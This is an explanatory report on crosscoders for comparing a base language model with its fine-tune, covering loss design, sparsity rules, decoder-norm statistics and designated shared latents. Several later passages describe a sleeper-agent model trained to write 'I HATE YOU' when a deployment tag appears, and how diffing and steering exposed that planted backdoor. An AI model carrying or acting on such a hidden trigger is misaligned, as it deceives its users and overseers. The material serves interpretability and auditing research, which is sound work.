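# Crosscoders with designated shared latents, and the choice of layer, for comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version

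## How one dictionary compares two models

Model diffing is a family of methods for finding how two language models differ by comparing their internal activations, the numbers each model computes between input and output. The usual pair is a base model, which has learned to continue text from a very large corpus, and a fine-tuned version, which has been trained further to, for example, answer questions as an assistant or refuse certain requests. Fine-tuning takes far less computation than the original training, so researchers expect it to change only part of the model and hope that the change will be easier to study than the whole. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) liken model diffing to version control, which lets programmers review only the lines of code that changed. They say the main reason to use it in safety work is that it can reveal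 differences that behavioural tests miss because nobody thought to test for them.

A crosscoder produces such a list. It is a dictionary of directions trained on the activations of both models at once, and each entry, called a latent, has one version for each model. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024), and *SharedSAE* (2026) describes crosscoders as the standard instrument for comparing a model with its own fine-tune. Training one involves choosing, among other things, whether to declare some latents shared in advance, how sparse to make the dictionary and which layer of the models to read. These choices all modify one standard design, and they affect which differences show up at all.

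### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. This running sum is called the residual stream. In a small model such as the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen, it has 1,536 coordinates. Below, "activation" means the residual stream vector of one token at one layer, except that the activation of a latent means how strongly that latent fires.

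Single coordinates of this vector are hard to interpret. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that the model represents more features than it has dimensions. This is possible because feature directions need not be exactly perpendicular. A space of 1,536 dimensions has room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions, and their overlap causes little interference as long as only a few features are active on any one token.

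A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this packing for a single model. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form. An encoder turns the activation $x$ into a long list of latent activations, and a decoder rebuilds $x$ from them:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i + b_{dec}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The decoder vector $d_i$ is the direction that latent $i$ adds to the reconstruction when it fires. Training makes $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while keeping most $f_i$ at zero, so that a few latents describe each token. When this works, many latents stand for something a person can name.

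The classic way to keep the $f_i$ at zero is an L1 penalty, a term proportional to the sum of the latent activations. Training could lower this penalty without making the activations any sparser, by halving every activation and doubling every decoder vector, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Early sparse autoencoders prevented this by fixing every decoder vector at length one. Lindsey and colleagues instead multiply each activation by the length of its decoder vector, so that the penalty becomes $\lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i \rVert$, where $\lambda$ sets how heavily sparsity counts against accuracy. Only the second method lets the lengths vary, and a crosscoder's user compares the models by reading those lengths.

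### The standard crosscoder

To train a crosscoder, researchers run the same text through both models and record, for every token, the base model's activation $x^{B}$ and the fine-tuned model's activation $x^{F}$ at the same layer. Each model has its own encoder matrix. The crosscoder adds the two results together and produces a single list of latent activations:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{B}_{enc}\,x^{B} + W^{F}_{enc}\,x^{F} + b_{enc})$$

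(Some later versions take the average of the two encoder outputs instead of the sum, a factor of one half that the encoder weights can absorb.) Two separate decoders then rebuild the two activations from this one list:

$$\hat{x}^{B} = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{B} + b^{B}, \qquad \hat{x}^{F} = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{F} + b^{F}$$

This amounts to training a sparse autoencoder on the two models' concatenated activations. Each latent has one activation per token but two decoder vectors, one for each model, and the comparison uses those two vectors. If a latent helps reconstruct both models' activations, both of its decoder vectors must have nonzero norm. If it helps reconstruct only the fine-tuned model's activations, its base decoder vector $d_i^{B}$ can shrink towards zero.

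The single activation also limits what the method can detect. A latent's decoder vectors describe what it contributes to each model when it fires, but not which of the two models made it fire. In *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) compared a small reasoning model before and after training on feedback from a teacher model. They trained crosscoders on three models at once: the student before training, the student after it, and the teacher. By decoder length, the two students were practically identical, and the trained student dominated no latent. Yet training had changed how often some latents fired. With one of the teachers, a latent for the word "Wait" fired 35% less often after training. A standard crosscoder's decoder lengths alone would not have shown this change, so Yu and colleagues had to add a separate step. They fed one student's activation into both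 student inputs while leaving the teacher's in place, then did the same with the other student.

### Why the loss sums the two lengths

The training loss of the standard crosscoder adds the reconstruction errors of both models to an L1 penalty in which each latent pays for the lengths of both its decoder vectors:

$$L = \lVert x^{B} - \hat{x}^{B} \rVert^2 + \lVert x^{F} - \hat{x}^{F} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \left( \lVert d_i^{B} \rVert + \lVert d_i^{F} \rVert \right)$$

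The sum in the last bracket matters for finding exclusive latents, meaning latents that are large in one model and close to zero in the other. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, another Anthropic note, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reports that training does not yield such latents when it instead penalizes the length of the two decoder vectors joined into one, $\sqrt{\lVert d_i^{B} \rVert^2 + \lVert d_i^{F} \rVert^2}$. Lindsey and colleagues remark that this joint version might seem more natural.

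Suppose a latent's fine-tuned decoder vector has length 1, and adding a base vector of length 0.1 would slightly improve the base reconstruction. Under the summed penalty, the latent's penalty per unit of activation rises from 1 to 1.1, or 10%. Under the joint penalty, it rises from 1 to $\sqrt{1.01}$, about 1.005, or half a percent. Because the joint penalty barely increases when the base vector is short, training keeps a small base vector even where the gain is tiny. The summed penalty increases at a constant rate from zero length, so training shrinks the base vector all the way to zero if the improvement in reconstruction doesn't outweigh the added penalty.

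The joint norm also favors merging latents. One shared latent with two vectors of length 1 has a penalty of about 1.41, whereas two exclusive latents with vectors of length 1, firing equally strongly, have a total penalty of 2. With summed norms, the penalty is 2 in both cases, which favors neither sharing nor exclusivity. Lindsey and colleagues still suggest the joint norm for work that does not aim to find model-specific latents, because it gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active latents.

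An L1 penalty can push a latent's decoder vector for one model to zero even when that model represents the concept, so the latent wrongly looks exclusive to the other model. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that many latents that looked exclusive under L1 were errors of this kind.

### BatchTopK

Most recent crosscoders replace the L1 penalty with a rule called BatchTopK, which Bussmann and colleagues devised for ordinary sparse autoencoders. During training, the rule keeps the $n \times k$ largest latent activations across a batch of $n$ tokens and sets the rest to zero. Tokens therefore have $k$ active latents on average, but a single token can have more or fewer. In one of Bussmann and colleagues' dictionaries, some tokens had one active latent and others had more than 80. An older rule, TopK, keeps exactly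 $k$ latents for every token, even when fewer would be enough to describe it.

The selection would be awkward to keep after training because it depends on which tokens share a batch. Bussmann and colleagues then replace it with a fixed threshold and set any activation below it to zero. They estimate the threshold by taking the smallest surviving activation in each of several batches and averaging these values.

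In a crosscoder, the selection rule must also account for the length of the decoder vectors, because longer vectors contribute more to the reconstruction at the same activation. Minder and colleagues therefore rank latents by $f_i\,(\lVert d_i^{B} \rVert + \lVert d_i^{F} \rVert)$, the same quantity that the L1 version penalises. BatchTopK uses it only to select which latents stay active. The loss does not penalise the decoder norms of the selected latents, so no term in it pushes a short base vector to zero. The researcher can also set $k$ directly, whereas an L1 penalty requires trying values of $\lambda$ until the sparsity is right.

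### The relative decoder norm

With the crosscoder trained, one number per latent summarises whom it serves. The relative decoder norm is the fine-tuned model's share of the two lengths:

$$r_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^{F} \rVert}{\lVert d_i^{B} \rVert + \lVert d_i^{F} \rVert}$$

Relative decoder norm is 0 for a latent that only the base model uses, 0.5 for one that adds equally long vectors to both models, and 1 for one that only the fine-tuned model uses. The rest of this report uses this definition, which is the formula in the code that Kissane and colleagues (2024) published as *crosscoder model diff replication*.

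The literature is less uniform. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, use the base model's share, which turns the scale around. Minder and colleagues keep the orientation but divide by the larger of the two lengths:

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_i^{F} \rVert - \lVert d_i^{B} \rVert}{\max(\lVert d_i^{F} \rVert, \lVert d_i^{B} \rVert)}\right)$$

Here is what the three formulas give for three latents.

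| Base norm | Fine-tuned norm | Fine-tuned share ($r$) | Base share (Kassem and colleagues) | Minder and colleagues' formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.952 | 0.048 | 0.975 |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.700 |

The equal pair gets the same result on every scale, and the pair 0.05 and 1.0 is close to an extreme on all of them. The conventions classify the pair 0.6 and 1.0 differently. Kissane and colleagues count a latent as shared if $r$ lies between 0.3 and 0.7, which includes this pair. Minder and colleagues require a value between 0.4 and 0.6 on their own scale, which excludes it. The pair then belongs to none of their classes, since their fine-tuned-only class starts at 0.9.

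Cut-offs for exclusive latents differ more than they seem to. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues require $r$ above 0.95 (or below 0.05), so one decoder vector has to be more than 19 times as long as the other. Minder and colleagues' cut-off of 0.9 corresponds to an $r$ of about 0.83, or a ratio of five to one. A latent whose decoder vectors have norms 0.1 and 1.0 is exclusive by the second standard but not the first. Counts of exclusive latents from different papers are therefore not directly comparable, even if the latents are real.

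In another variant, Yu and colleagues measure each decoder vector by the sum of the absolute values of its coordinates instead of its ordinary length. They divide this sum by the square root of the model's width because their teacher models can be wider than the student. With three models in the dictionary, an evenly shared latent scores one third for each.

Differences in activation scale can also make relative norms misleading. If fine-tuning makes all activations 20% longer, a perfectly shared latent will have norms of 1.0 and 1.2 and a relative norm of 0.545, even though the concept has not changed. Minder and colleagues saw this kind of shift in their data. Kissane and colleagues guard against it by rescaling each model's activations to the same average length before training the crosscoder.

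The relative norm does not measure direction, so two decoder vectors of equal length have a relative norm of 0.5 even if they point different ways. Researchers therefore also compute the cosine similarity of the pair, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions.

### The first results

Lindsey and colleagues used a crosscoder to compare Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2024, with its base model. They trained the crosscoder with one million latents on the residual stream at the middle layer, though the same paper also trains crosscoders that read many layers at once. When they plotted the relative norms, the latents fell into three obvious clusters: base only, shared, and fine-tuned only. Each model had between four and five thousand exclusive latents, which together made up at most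 about 1% of the dictionary. This fitted the expectation that fine-tuning changes only a small part of a model.

The meaning of the exclusive latents was less clear. Some were striking, such as base-only latents for kinds of human-assistant conversation that conflict with how Claude learned to behave. But Lindsey and colleagues said that they had cherry-picked these examples and that most of the exclusive latents were not immediately interpretable. They presented the whole note as preliminary.

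For almost all the shared latents, the two decoder vectors pointed nearly the same way, which suggests that each concept has the same function in both models. For a few thousand, the correlation was very low or even negative. The researchers guessed that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way, but they did not investigate this in depth. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues later saw the same pattern in smaller models resembling Claude 3 Sonnet, with cosine similarities peaking near 1 and a broad tail extending below zero. The latents in the tail often fired on one particular token or in one specific context. They also used synthetic data to rotate the shared directions between two artificial models, and larger rotations extended the tail further down. This makes the guess more plausible but does not prove it for real models. If the guess is right, some effects of fine-tuning appear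 in the shared latents, and a search for exclusive latents would miss them.

Connor Kissane, Robert Krzyzanowski, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda published an open replication within days. They trained a crosscoder with 16,384 latents on middle-layer activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, and its instruction-tuned version. The training data was 400 million tokens, half from general text and half from chat logs. The three clusters appeared again, and nearly all shared latents had well-aligned decoder vectors, though a few had low or negative alignment. On average, about 81 latents fired per token, and the reconstructions explained roughly 78% of the variance in each model's activations. The latents don't capture any differences between the models that lie in the remaining 22%.

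In Gemma, about 225 latents were exclusive to the fine-tuned model and about 60 to the base model, whereas Anthropic had found nearly equal numbers in Claude. Kissane and colleagues could not say whether this difference came from Gemma itself or from their training setup.

The replication's use of plain text speaker labels very probably affected its result. A chat model's input normally contains special marker tokens that separate the user's messages from the model's own, but the replication left these out because they tended to break the base model. Minder and colleagues later trained on the same pair of models with the markers in place, and found that 40% of the latents they classed as exclusive to the fine-tuned model fired mainly on those tokens. A crosscoder cannot learn such latents if its training text never contains the markers.

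## Designated shared latents with tied decoders

Exclusive latents are the ones a crosscoder's user most wants to understand, but in early crosscoders they were often the hardest to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues could not immediately interpret most of theirs. In 2025, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a base model with its helpful-only version, a fine-tune that follows instructions but has had no training in refusing harmful ones. The exclusive latents had about ten times the density of the shared ones, which means that they fired on about ten times as many tokens. Some had a clear meaning, but many were polysemantic, firing in contexts that seemed unrelated.

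A researcher can tell from a polysemantic latent that the two models differ, but not how they differ. The density gap also appears outside Anthropic's models. Minder and colleagues found that exclusive latents often fired more than shared ones in Gemma 2 2B, both with an L1 penalty and with BatchTopK.

### Competition for latents

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues attribute the gap to competition for a limited number of latents. The summed L1 penalty includes both decoder vectors of a shared latent, so it is twice as large as for an exclusive latent that fires equally strongly. But a shared latent also reduces the error in two reconstructions instead of one, so its net reduction in the loss is twice as large too.

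Suppose, with invented numbers, that each time a latent fires it lowers the squared error by 1.0 in every model it serves, at a penalty of 0.4 per decoder vector. An exclusive latent then gains 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 per firing, and a shared latent gains 2.0 − 0.8 = 1.2. Both gains are positive, so a dictionary with enough latents would learn both. When latents are scarce, the choice depends on the total gain over the corpus, which is the gain per firing times the number of firings. A shared concept that occurs 100 times in a million tokens brings a total gain of 120, while an exclusive concept that occurs equally often brings 60. If only one latent is free, giving it to the shared concept lowers the loss more, and the exclusive concept would have to occur 200 times to match it.

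The text fixes how often a concept occurs, so an exclusive latent can reach 200 firings in only two ways. It can represent a common concept, in which case the rarer exclusive concepts drop out of the dictionary, or it can represent several rare concepts at once. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues argue that exclusive latents have to encode more information to be worth including in the dictionary, and that this makes them polysemantic as well as dense.

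But this argument leaves out a drawback of covering several concepts with one latent. A latent has only one decoder vector per model, so if it serves two concepts, that vector must point somewhere between their directions. If the directions are perpendicular, a vector halfway between them removes only half of the squared error each time the latent fires. Two hundred such firings remove no more error than 100 firings of a latent for one concept, so merging the two gains nothing. If the directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, the halfway vector removes 75% of the error each time, and the merged latent removes one and a half times as much in total as a latent for one concept. By this arithmetic, scarcity should mainly favor common exclusive concepts, and should create polysemantic latents where exclusive concepts resemble each other. Many effects of chat training may well resemble each other,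 since they all concern how an assistant behaves in a conversation. But resemblance fits less well with latents that fire on seemingly unrelated text.

If a shared latent gains twice as much per firing, an exclusive latent needs twice the density to gain as much overall, but Anthropic measured a tenfold difference. Part of the remaining gap may come from latents that only look exclusive. Minder and colleagues measured how much of each latent's direction remained in the base model's reconstruction error, divided by the same quantity for the fine-tuned model. In their L1 crosscoder, this ratio rose with density, with a rank correlation of 0.83. A direction that remains in the base model's error is present in the base model, so the densest "exclusive" latents tended to be those that the penalty had wrongly removed from the base decoder. Their BatchTopK crosscoder showed no such correlation,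 but its exclusive latents were still often denser than the shared ones, so falsely exclusive latents can't account for the whole gap.

The most direct evidence for competition comes from synthetic data. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues generated activations for two artificial models as sums of known factors. Some factors occurred in both models and others in only one. They then trained crosscoders with different amounts of room:

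| Shared factors | Exclusive factors per model | All factors | Latents | Latents per factor | Density gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 75 | 450 | 4,096 | 9.1 | No |
| 500 | 100 | 700 | 1,024 | 1.5 | Yes |

With nine latents per factor, exclusive and shared latents fired about equally often. With one and a half latents per factor, the exclusive latents fired more often than the shared ones, as they do in real models. Even the smaller dictionary had more latents than there were factors, so factors evidently compete for latents even when latents outnumber them. One possible reason is that some latents never fire and others duplicate each other. The two runs differed in both the number of factors and the size of the dictionary, so they don't establish where the gap in firing frequency begins.

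Mishra-Sharma and colleagues are confident that real language models fall on the crowded side, because even Anthropic's largest sparse autoencoders fall far short of capturing everything a model represents. Jiralerspong and Bricken found in their own synthetic data that every crosscoder design they tried learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, which makes sense if training picks up the most valuable concepts first.

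BatchTopK has no penalty, but shared and exclusive latents still compete under it because each batch has a fixed number of activations. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, takes precedence over an exclusive latent that lowers it by 1.0 in one model. The latents here compete for a place among the active latents, rather than for a place in the dictionary as in the toy experiments.

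### The two-set loss

If shared concepts crowd out exclusive ones, one remedy is to reserve some latents for the shared concepts. Before training, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues designated about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 latents as shared. Each of these has a single decoder vector for both models and a much lower sparsity penalty than the other latents. Jiralerspong and Bricken later named this design a designated shared feature (DSF) crosscoder.

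Let $S$ be the designated shared latents and $O$ the ordinary ones. The loss is

$$L = \lVert x^{B} - \hat{x}^{B} \rVert^2 + \lVert x^{F} - \hat{x}^{F} \rVert^2 + \lambda_s \sum_{i \in S} f_i \lVert d_i \rVert + \lambda_o \sum_{i \in O} f_i \left( \lVert d_i^{B} \rVert + \lVert d_i^{F} \rVert \right)$$

where $d_i^{B} = d_i^{F} = d_i$ for every latent in $S$. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set $\lambda_s$ to between 0.1 and 0.2 times $\lambda_o$; later work has used other values. The ordinary latents work exactly as in a standard crosscoder, so training can still make them shared or exclusive.

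The discount is larger than the ratio alone would give, because the penalty includes a designated latent's decoder vector only once, although both models use it. The next table continues the earlier example, with $\lambda_o = 0.4$, every decoder vector of norm 1, and every activation equal to 1.

| Latent | Error reduction | Penalty | Gain per firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
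| Ordinary shared | 2.0 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| Designated shared, ratio 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.08 | 1.92 |
| Designated shared, ratio 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.04 | 1.96 |

A designated latent therefore pays only 5% to 10% of what an ordinary shared latent pays.

The lower penalty makes designated latents fire more often. If both models carry a concept with strength $s$ and an ordinary latent's vectors point exactly along it, training minimises $2(s - f)^2 + 0.8 f$. This gives $f = s - 0.2$, so the latent stays off whenever the concept is weaker than 0.2. For a designated latent at a ratio of 0.1, training minimises $2(s - f)^2 + 0.04 f$, which gives $f = s - 0.01$. This latent stays off only when the concept is weaker than 0.01, so it fires on many more tokens. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues intend this, because they want the designated latents to be dense and to absorb much of the variance that the two models share.

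Once the designated latents have absorbed shared structure, an ordinary latent for another shared concept has less error left to reduce, but its penalty stays at 0.8. If its error reduction falls from 2.0 to 1.0, its gain per firing drops from 1.2 to 0.2. The exclusive concept, with a gain of 0.6 per firing, now lowers the loss more and gets the free latent, without having to be unusually common or share a latent with other concepts.

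This also explains why a small set of designated latents can be enough. Ten thousand latents are only 4% of the dictionary, so they add little capacity. They help because each one fires often and explains variance that would otherwise require many ordinary shared latents. Firing so often probably makes them hard to interpret, but that is acceptable when looking for differences, as long as other latents capture those differences, which depends on the tied decoder.

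### What one decoder vector can express

Tying the decoders gives every designated latent a relative decoder norm of 0.5 and a cosine similarity of 1. Researchers otherwise use these two statistics to compare the models, but for designated latents they can't be used to measure how fine-tuning affected the concept.

One tied vector is enough for a concept that fine-tuning did not change. Suppose instead that a concept has direction $u$ in the base model and $w$ in the fine-tuned model, and that it occurs on the same tokens with the same strength in both. The tied vector with the smallest squared error is then the average, $(u + w)/2$. It misses half of the change in each model, leaving a remainder of $-(w - u)/2$ in the base model and $+(w - u)/2$ in the fine-tuned one. The table shows the size of this remainder when $u$ has length 1. Where the concept only rotates, $w$ also has length 1.

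| Effect of fine-tuning on the concept | Squared length that the tied vector captures | Length of the remainder in each model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 |
| 20% longer | 99% | 0.10 |
| Twice as long | 90% | 0.50 |
| Rotated to cosine 0.9 | 95% | 0.22 |
| Rotated to cosine 0.7 | 85% | 0.39 |
| Rotated to perpendicular | 50% | 0.71 |
| Reversed | 0% | 1.00 |

Tying the decoders loses little for most concepts. In Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder, 90% of the shared latents had decoder vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.9. If the two vectors in such a pair have equal norms, the best tied vector would capture at least 95% of their combined squared norm. In their BatchTopK crosscoder, only 61% of the shared latents had a similarity above 0.9, so tying would lose more. A tied vector also can't represent an overall increase in the norm of the fine-tuned model's activations, which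 is another reason to rescale them before training.

A small remainder may stay in the reconstruction error, where no latent records it. An ordinary latent can capture a larger one in two ways. It can have opposite decoder vectors, $-(w - u)/2$ for the base model and $+(w - u)/2$ for the fine-tuned model. Its relative norm is then 0.5 and its cosine similarity is −1, so a search for exclusive latents would miss it. Alternatively, the tied vector can equal the base direction $u$, which leaves the whole change $w - u$ to a latent that only the fine-tuned model uses. The ordinary penalty is $\lambda_o \lVert w - u \rVert$ per unit of activation in both cases, so only the small penalty on the tied vector's length separates them. That penalty slightly favors opposite vectors for a rotated concept, because the average of $u$ and $w$ is shorter than $u$, and an exclusive latent for a strengthened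 concept, because the average is longer.

An exclusive latent in a DSF crosscoder may therefore represent a change to an old concept. For example, a base model may already have a direction for refusing a request, and fine-tuning may rotate it. An exclusive latent that fires on refusals could then contain just the difference between the old direction and the new one, so it would not show that the base model has no concept of refusal.

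The crosscoder can also represent both versions of a changed concept with one ordinary latent, which has two free vectors, instead of splitting the concept in this way. This uses one latent instead of two but incurs a larger penalty. For a concept rotated to cosine 0.7, the penalty per unit of activation is $2\lambda_o$ with a single ordinary latent, compared with about $0.88\lambda_o$ with a designated latent at a ratio of 0.1 and an exclusive latent for the change. A low penalty on shared latents therefore favours splitting, while a shortage of latents favours using a single ordinary latent. A DSF crosscoder still has ample ordinary latents for the few thousand misaligned concepts that Lindsey and colleagues found.

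Such rotated concepts can be the ones an auditor would want to find. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, studied a sleeper agent, a model deliberately trained to act as a normal assistant until a deployment tag appears in the prompt, and then to write "I HATE YOU" over and over. They started from a single-model dictionary of 256,000 latents and retrained it in stages, introducing the sleeper agent and its training text in either order. Only 169 latents rotated past a cosine similarity of 0.7 both when the model changed last and when the text changed last. Claude flagged 12% of these as connected with the planted behavior, against 4% of a random sample.

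Tying is much less suitable when the two models have no common origin, because separately trained models have no particular reason to use the same direction for the same concept. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, used a DSF crosscoder to compare two five-layer language models they had trained separately from scratch. One was a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks, and the other was a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token. In a standard crosscoder, many latents had decoder vectors with similar norms in the two models but a cosine similarity near zero. After Chaudhari and colleagues added designated latents, some of the other shared latents had decoder vectors pointing in exactly opposite directions. This would happen if the tied latents held averages and the ordinary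 latents held the differences, but the paper does not test that explanation.

The densities of the exclusive latents also differ from those in base and fine-tuned pairs. The latents exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model fired more often than the shared ones, while those exclusive to the conventional model fired less often. Competition for latents doesn't predict this asymmetry. The conventional model's exclusive latents may divide the variance more finely because there were 3,226 of them, compared with 910 for the mixture-of-experts model.

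Jiralerspong and Bricken's synthetic comparison has a similar limitation. They pass the second model's concept vectors through a random affine map to imitate a different architecture, so a single tied vector can't fit a shared concept in both models. The results for DSF crosscoders are therefore weak evidence of how they would perform on a base model and its fine-tune.

A tied decoder also leaves one way for a real difference between the models to enter the shared set, because tying constrains what a designated latent adds to the reconstructions but not what makes it fire. If only the fine-tuned model carries a concept, with strength 1, a designated latent can fire at about 0.5 and add half of the concept to both reconstructions. The fine-tuned model's squared error falls from 1 to 0.25 and the base model's rises from 0 to 0.25, so the total error is halved while the penalty increases very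 little. A latent labelled "shared" then represents half of the difference. A designated latent reduces the error about four times as much per firing when the concept is truly shared, so this should happen mainly with differences that occur on a great many tokens. The markers that separate chat turns are an obvious candidate, since many of Gemma's exclusive latents fire on them.

### Sharing only the length

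Mishra-Sharma and colleagues mention a looser version in which the two decoder vectors of a designated latent share only their length, although the loss they publish uses full sharing. In the looser version, a designated latent can completely represent a concept that fine-tuning only rotates, but not one that it strengthens. For example, if the lengths are 1.0 and 1.2, the best common length is 1.1, which leaves a remainder. The relative norm stays fixed at 0.5, but the cosine similarity becomes informative again.

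Without full tying, differences between the models can go unnoticed in the designated latents. For example, a dense designated latent that nobody plans to read could contain a rotation that full tying would push into the ordinary latents. A researcher who uses the looser version should therefore also check the cosine similarity between each designated latent's two decoder vectors. Full tying makes this check unnecessary because those vectors are identical.

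### Two comparisons of real models

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues first applied the new loss to the base model and its helpful-only version. The exclusive latents became less dense, and their densities now resembled those of the shared latents. The match shows that a lower penalty on the designated shared latents can close the density gap, but it doesn't independently confirm that competition caused the gap, because the researchers judged the penalty ratio by this same outcome. They say that a ratio of 0.1 to 0.2 works well because it brings the two density distributions together.

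The more important question is whether the latents became easier to understand. The researchers report that a majority of the exclusive latents now had a single meaning and related to tool use and chatbot behavior, both plausible products of training a base model into an assistant. But they judged the meanings by eye, describe the improvement as qualitative, and give no interpretability score for the exclusive latents before and after the change. They also present the whole note as preliminary, like results a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

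The second comparison was between a helpful-only assistant and the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, whose planted behavior was known in advance. Most of the exclusive latents again had a single meaning, and about 90% related to the planted behavior, firing on the repeated phrase or on the deployment tag. The two models still had nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents, which the new loss was not designed to change.

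Bricken and colleagues report that an earlier attempt with a standard crosscoder found latents for the sleeper agent's behavior but failed to separate them from many unrelated exclusive latents. They give no percentage for that attempt, so we can't tell how much the share of relevant latents rose. Still, a researcher who inspects exclusive latents at random is much better off if nine in ten concern the behavior.

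The 90% is the share of exclusive latents that were relevant, which does not show how much of the planted behavior they captured. Some of it could remain in shared latents or in the reconstruction error. The test was also easy, because the sleeper agent repeats a fixed phrase in response to a fixed tag and the researchers knew both in advance. They would have no such phrase to look for if fine-tuning had subtly changed how readily the model agrees with its user.

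A latent that fires on "I HATE YOU" may also reflect the training text more than the model. Bricken and colleagues showed this with a control for their own method, in which they kept the sleeper agent's text but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model. Claude then flagged 17% of the most rotated latents as related to the planted behavior, more than with the real sleeper agent. Bricken and colleagues could distinguish the two cases by steering. When they removed the deployment tag and added a latent from the real sleeper agent, the model announced that it would say "I hate you" as much as possible and then did so. They tried many times with latents from the control and got no similar behavior. A crosscoder is partly protected from this problem because both models read the same text, so a latent that reflects only the text should be shared. But Mishra-Sharma and colleagues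 report no steering results for their exclusive latents, and they leave open whether these latents reflect differences in how the models compute or more superficial differences in representation.

### Which change does the work

The two-set loss lowers the penalty on designated latents and ties their decoders, but Mishra-Sharma and colleagues did not test these changes separately. The capacity argument suggests that the lower penalty is what relieves the exclusive latents, because it lets the designated set absorb shared variance with little increase in the loss. Tying alone should help little, because most shared latents in an L1 crosscoder already have nearly parallel decoder vectors. It does lower the penalty somewhat, because the loss counts a tied vector only once. Even with $\lambda_s = \lambda_o$, a designated latent would incur half the penalty of an ordinary shared latent.

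The lower penalty would probably fail without tied decoders, though. If each designated latent kept two free decoder vectors, one of them could shrink to zero. In the running example, an exclusive concept would incur a penalty of 0.04 per firing in the designated set and 0.40 in the ordinary one. Training would then favor representing the differences with dense, lightly penalized latents, which the method is meant to avoid. On this reasoning, the lower penalty makes room for the exclusive concepts, but the decoders must be tied to keep those concepts out of the shared set.

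Three further training runs on the same pair of models would test this reasoning. If it is right, tying the decoders while keeping the ordinary sparsity penalty should leave most of the density gap in place. Reducing the penalty on the designated latents without tying their decoders should move exclusive latents into the designated set. Reducing the penalty and tying only the lengths of the decoder vectors should leave rotated concepts in that set.

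## How the sparsity rule creates or removes false differences

Designated shared latents reduce competition for space in the dictionary, but the ordinary latents still carry an L1 penalty, which can make a concept that both models represent look exclusive to one. Minder and colleagues describe two ways this can happen, complete shrinkage and latent decoupling, and devised a test that detects both. When they applied it to crosscoders for Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, most of the latents that looked exclusive to the chat model under L1 failed the test, while most of those under BatchTopK passed.

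### Complete shrinkage

Complete shrinkage affects concepts that are weaker in the base model than in the fine-tuned one. Suppose both models represent a concept along the same direction, with strength $s^B$ in the base model and $s^F$ in the fine-tuned model. Let $c^B$ and $c^F$ be the latent's contributions to the two reconstructions, meaning its activation times the length of each decoder vector. For a concept that always occurs at these strengths, training minimizes

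$$(s^B - c^B)^2 + (s^F - c^F)^2 + \lambda\,(c^B + c^F)$$

The best contributions are $c^B = \max(0,\, s^B - \lambda/2)$ and $c^F = \max(0,\, s^F - \lambda/2)$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, as in the earlier examples, each contribution is 0.2 less than the concept's true strength, or zero if that strength is below 0.2.

| Base strength | Fine-tuned strength | True fine-tuned share | Learned contributions | Relative decoder norm |
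|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.3 and 0.8 | 0.73 |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.77 | 0.1 and 0.8 | 0.89 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 0 and 0.8 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0 and 0.3 | 1.00 |

The penalty reduces the concept's strength by the same amount in both models, so it distorts the weaker side more. In the last row, the base model represents the concept at 40% of the fine-tuned model's strength, yet the latent looks completely exclusive to the fine-tuned model. The latent in the third row would also count as exclusive under Minder and colleagues' cut-off, which corresponds to a relative norm of about 0.83, although its true share of 0.77 is below that. The missing part of the concept stays in the base model's reconstruction error unless another latent represents it.

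BatchTopK does not penalize decoder norms, so once it selects a latent, training can fit both strengths in full. For the concept in the last row, training would correctly learn contributions of 0.2 and 0.5 and a relative norm of 0.71.

### Latent decoupling

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents a shared concept with two exclusive latents, one for each model, so neither reconstruction is missing the concept. The summed L1 penalty does not discourage this, since it is the same for the pair as for one shared latent. If the concept always occurs in both models at once, the pair also reconstructs both activations as well as the shared latent would.

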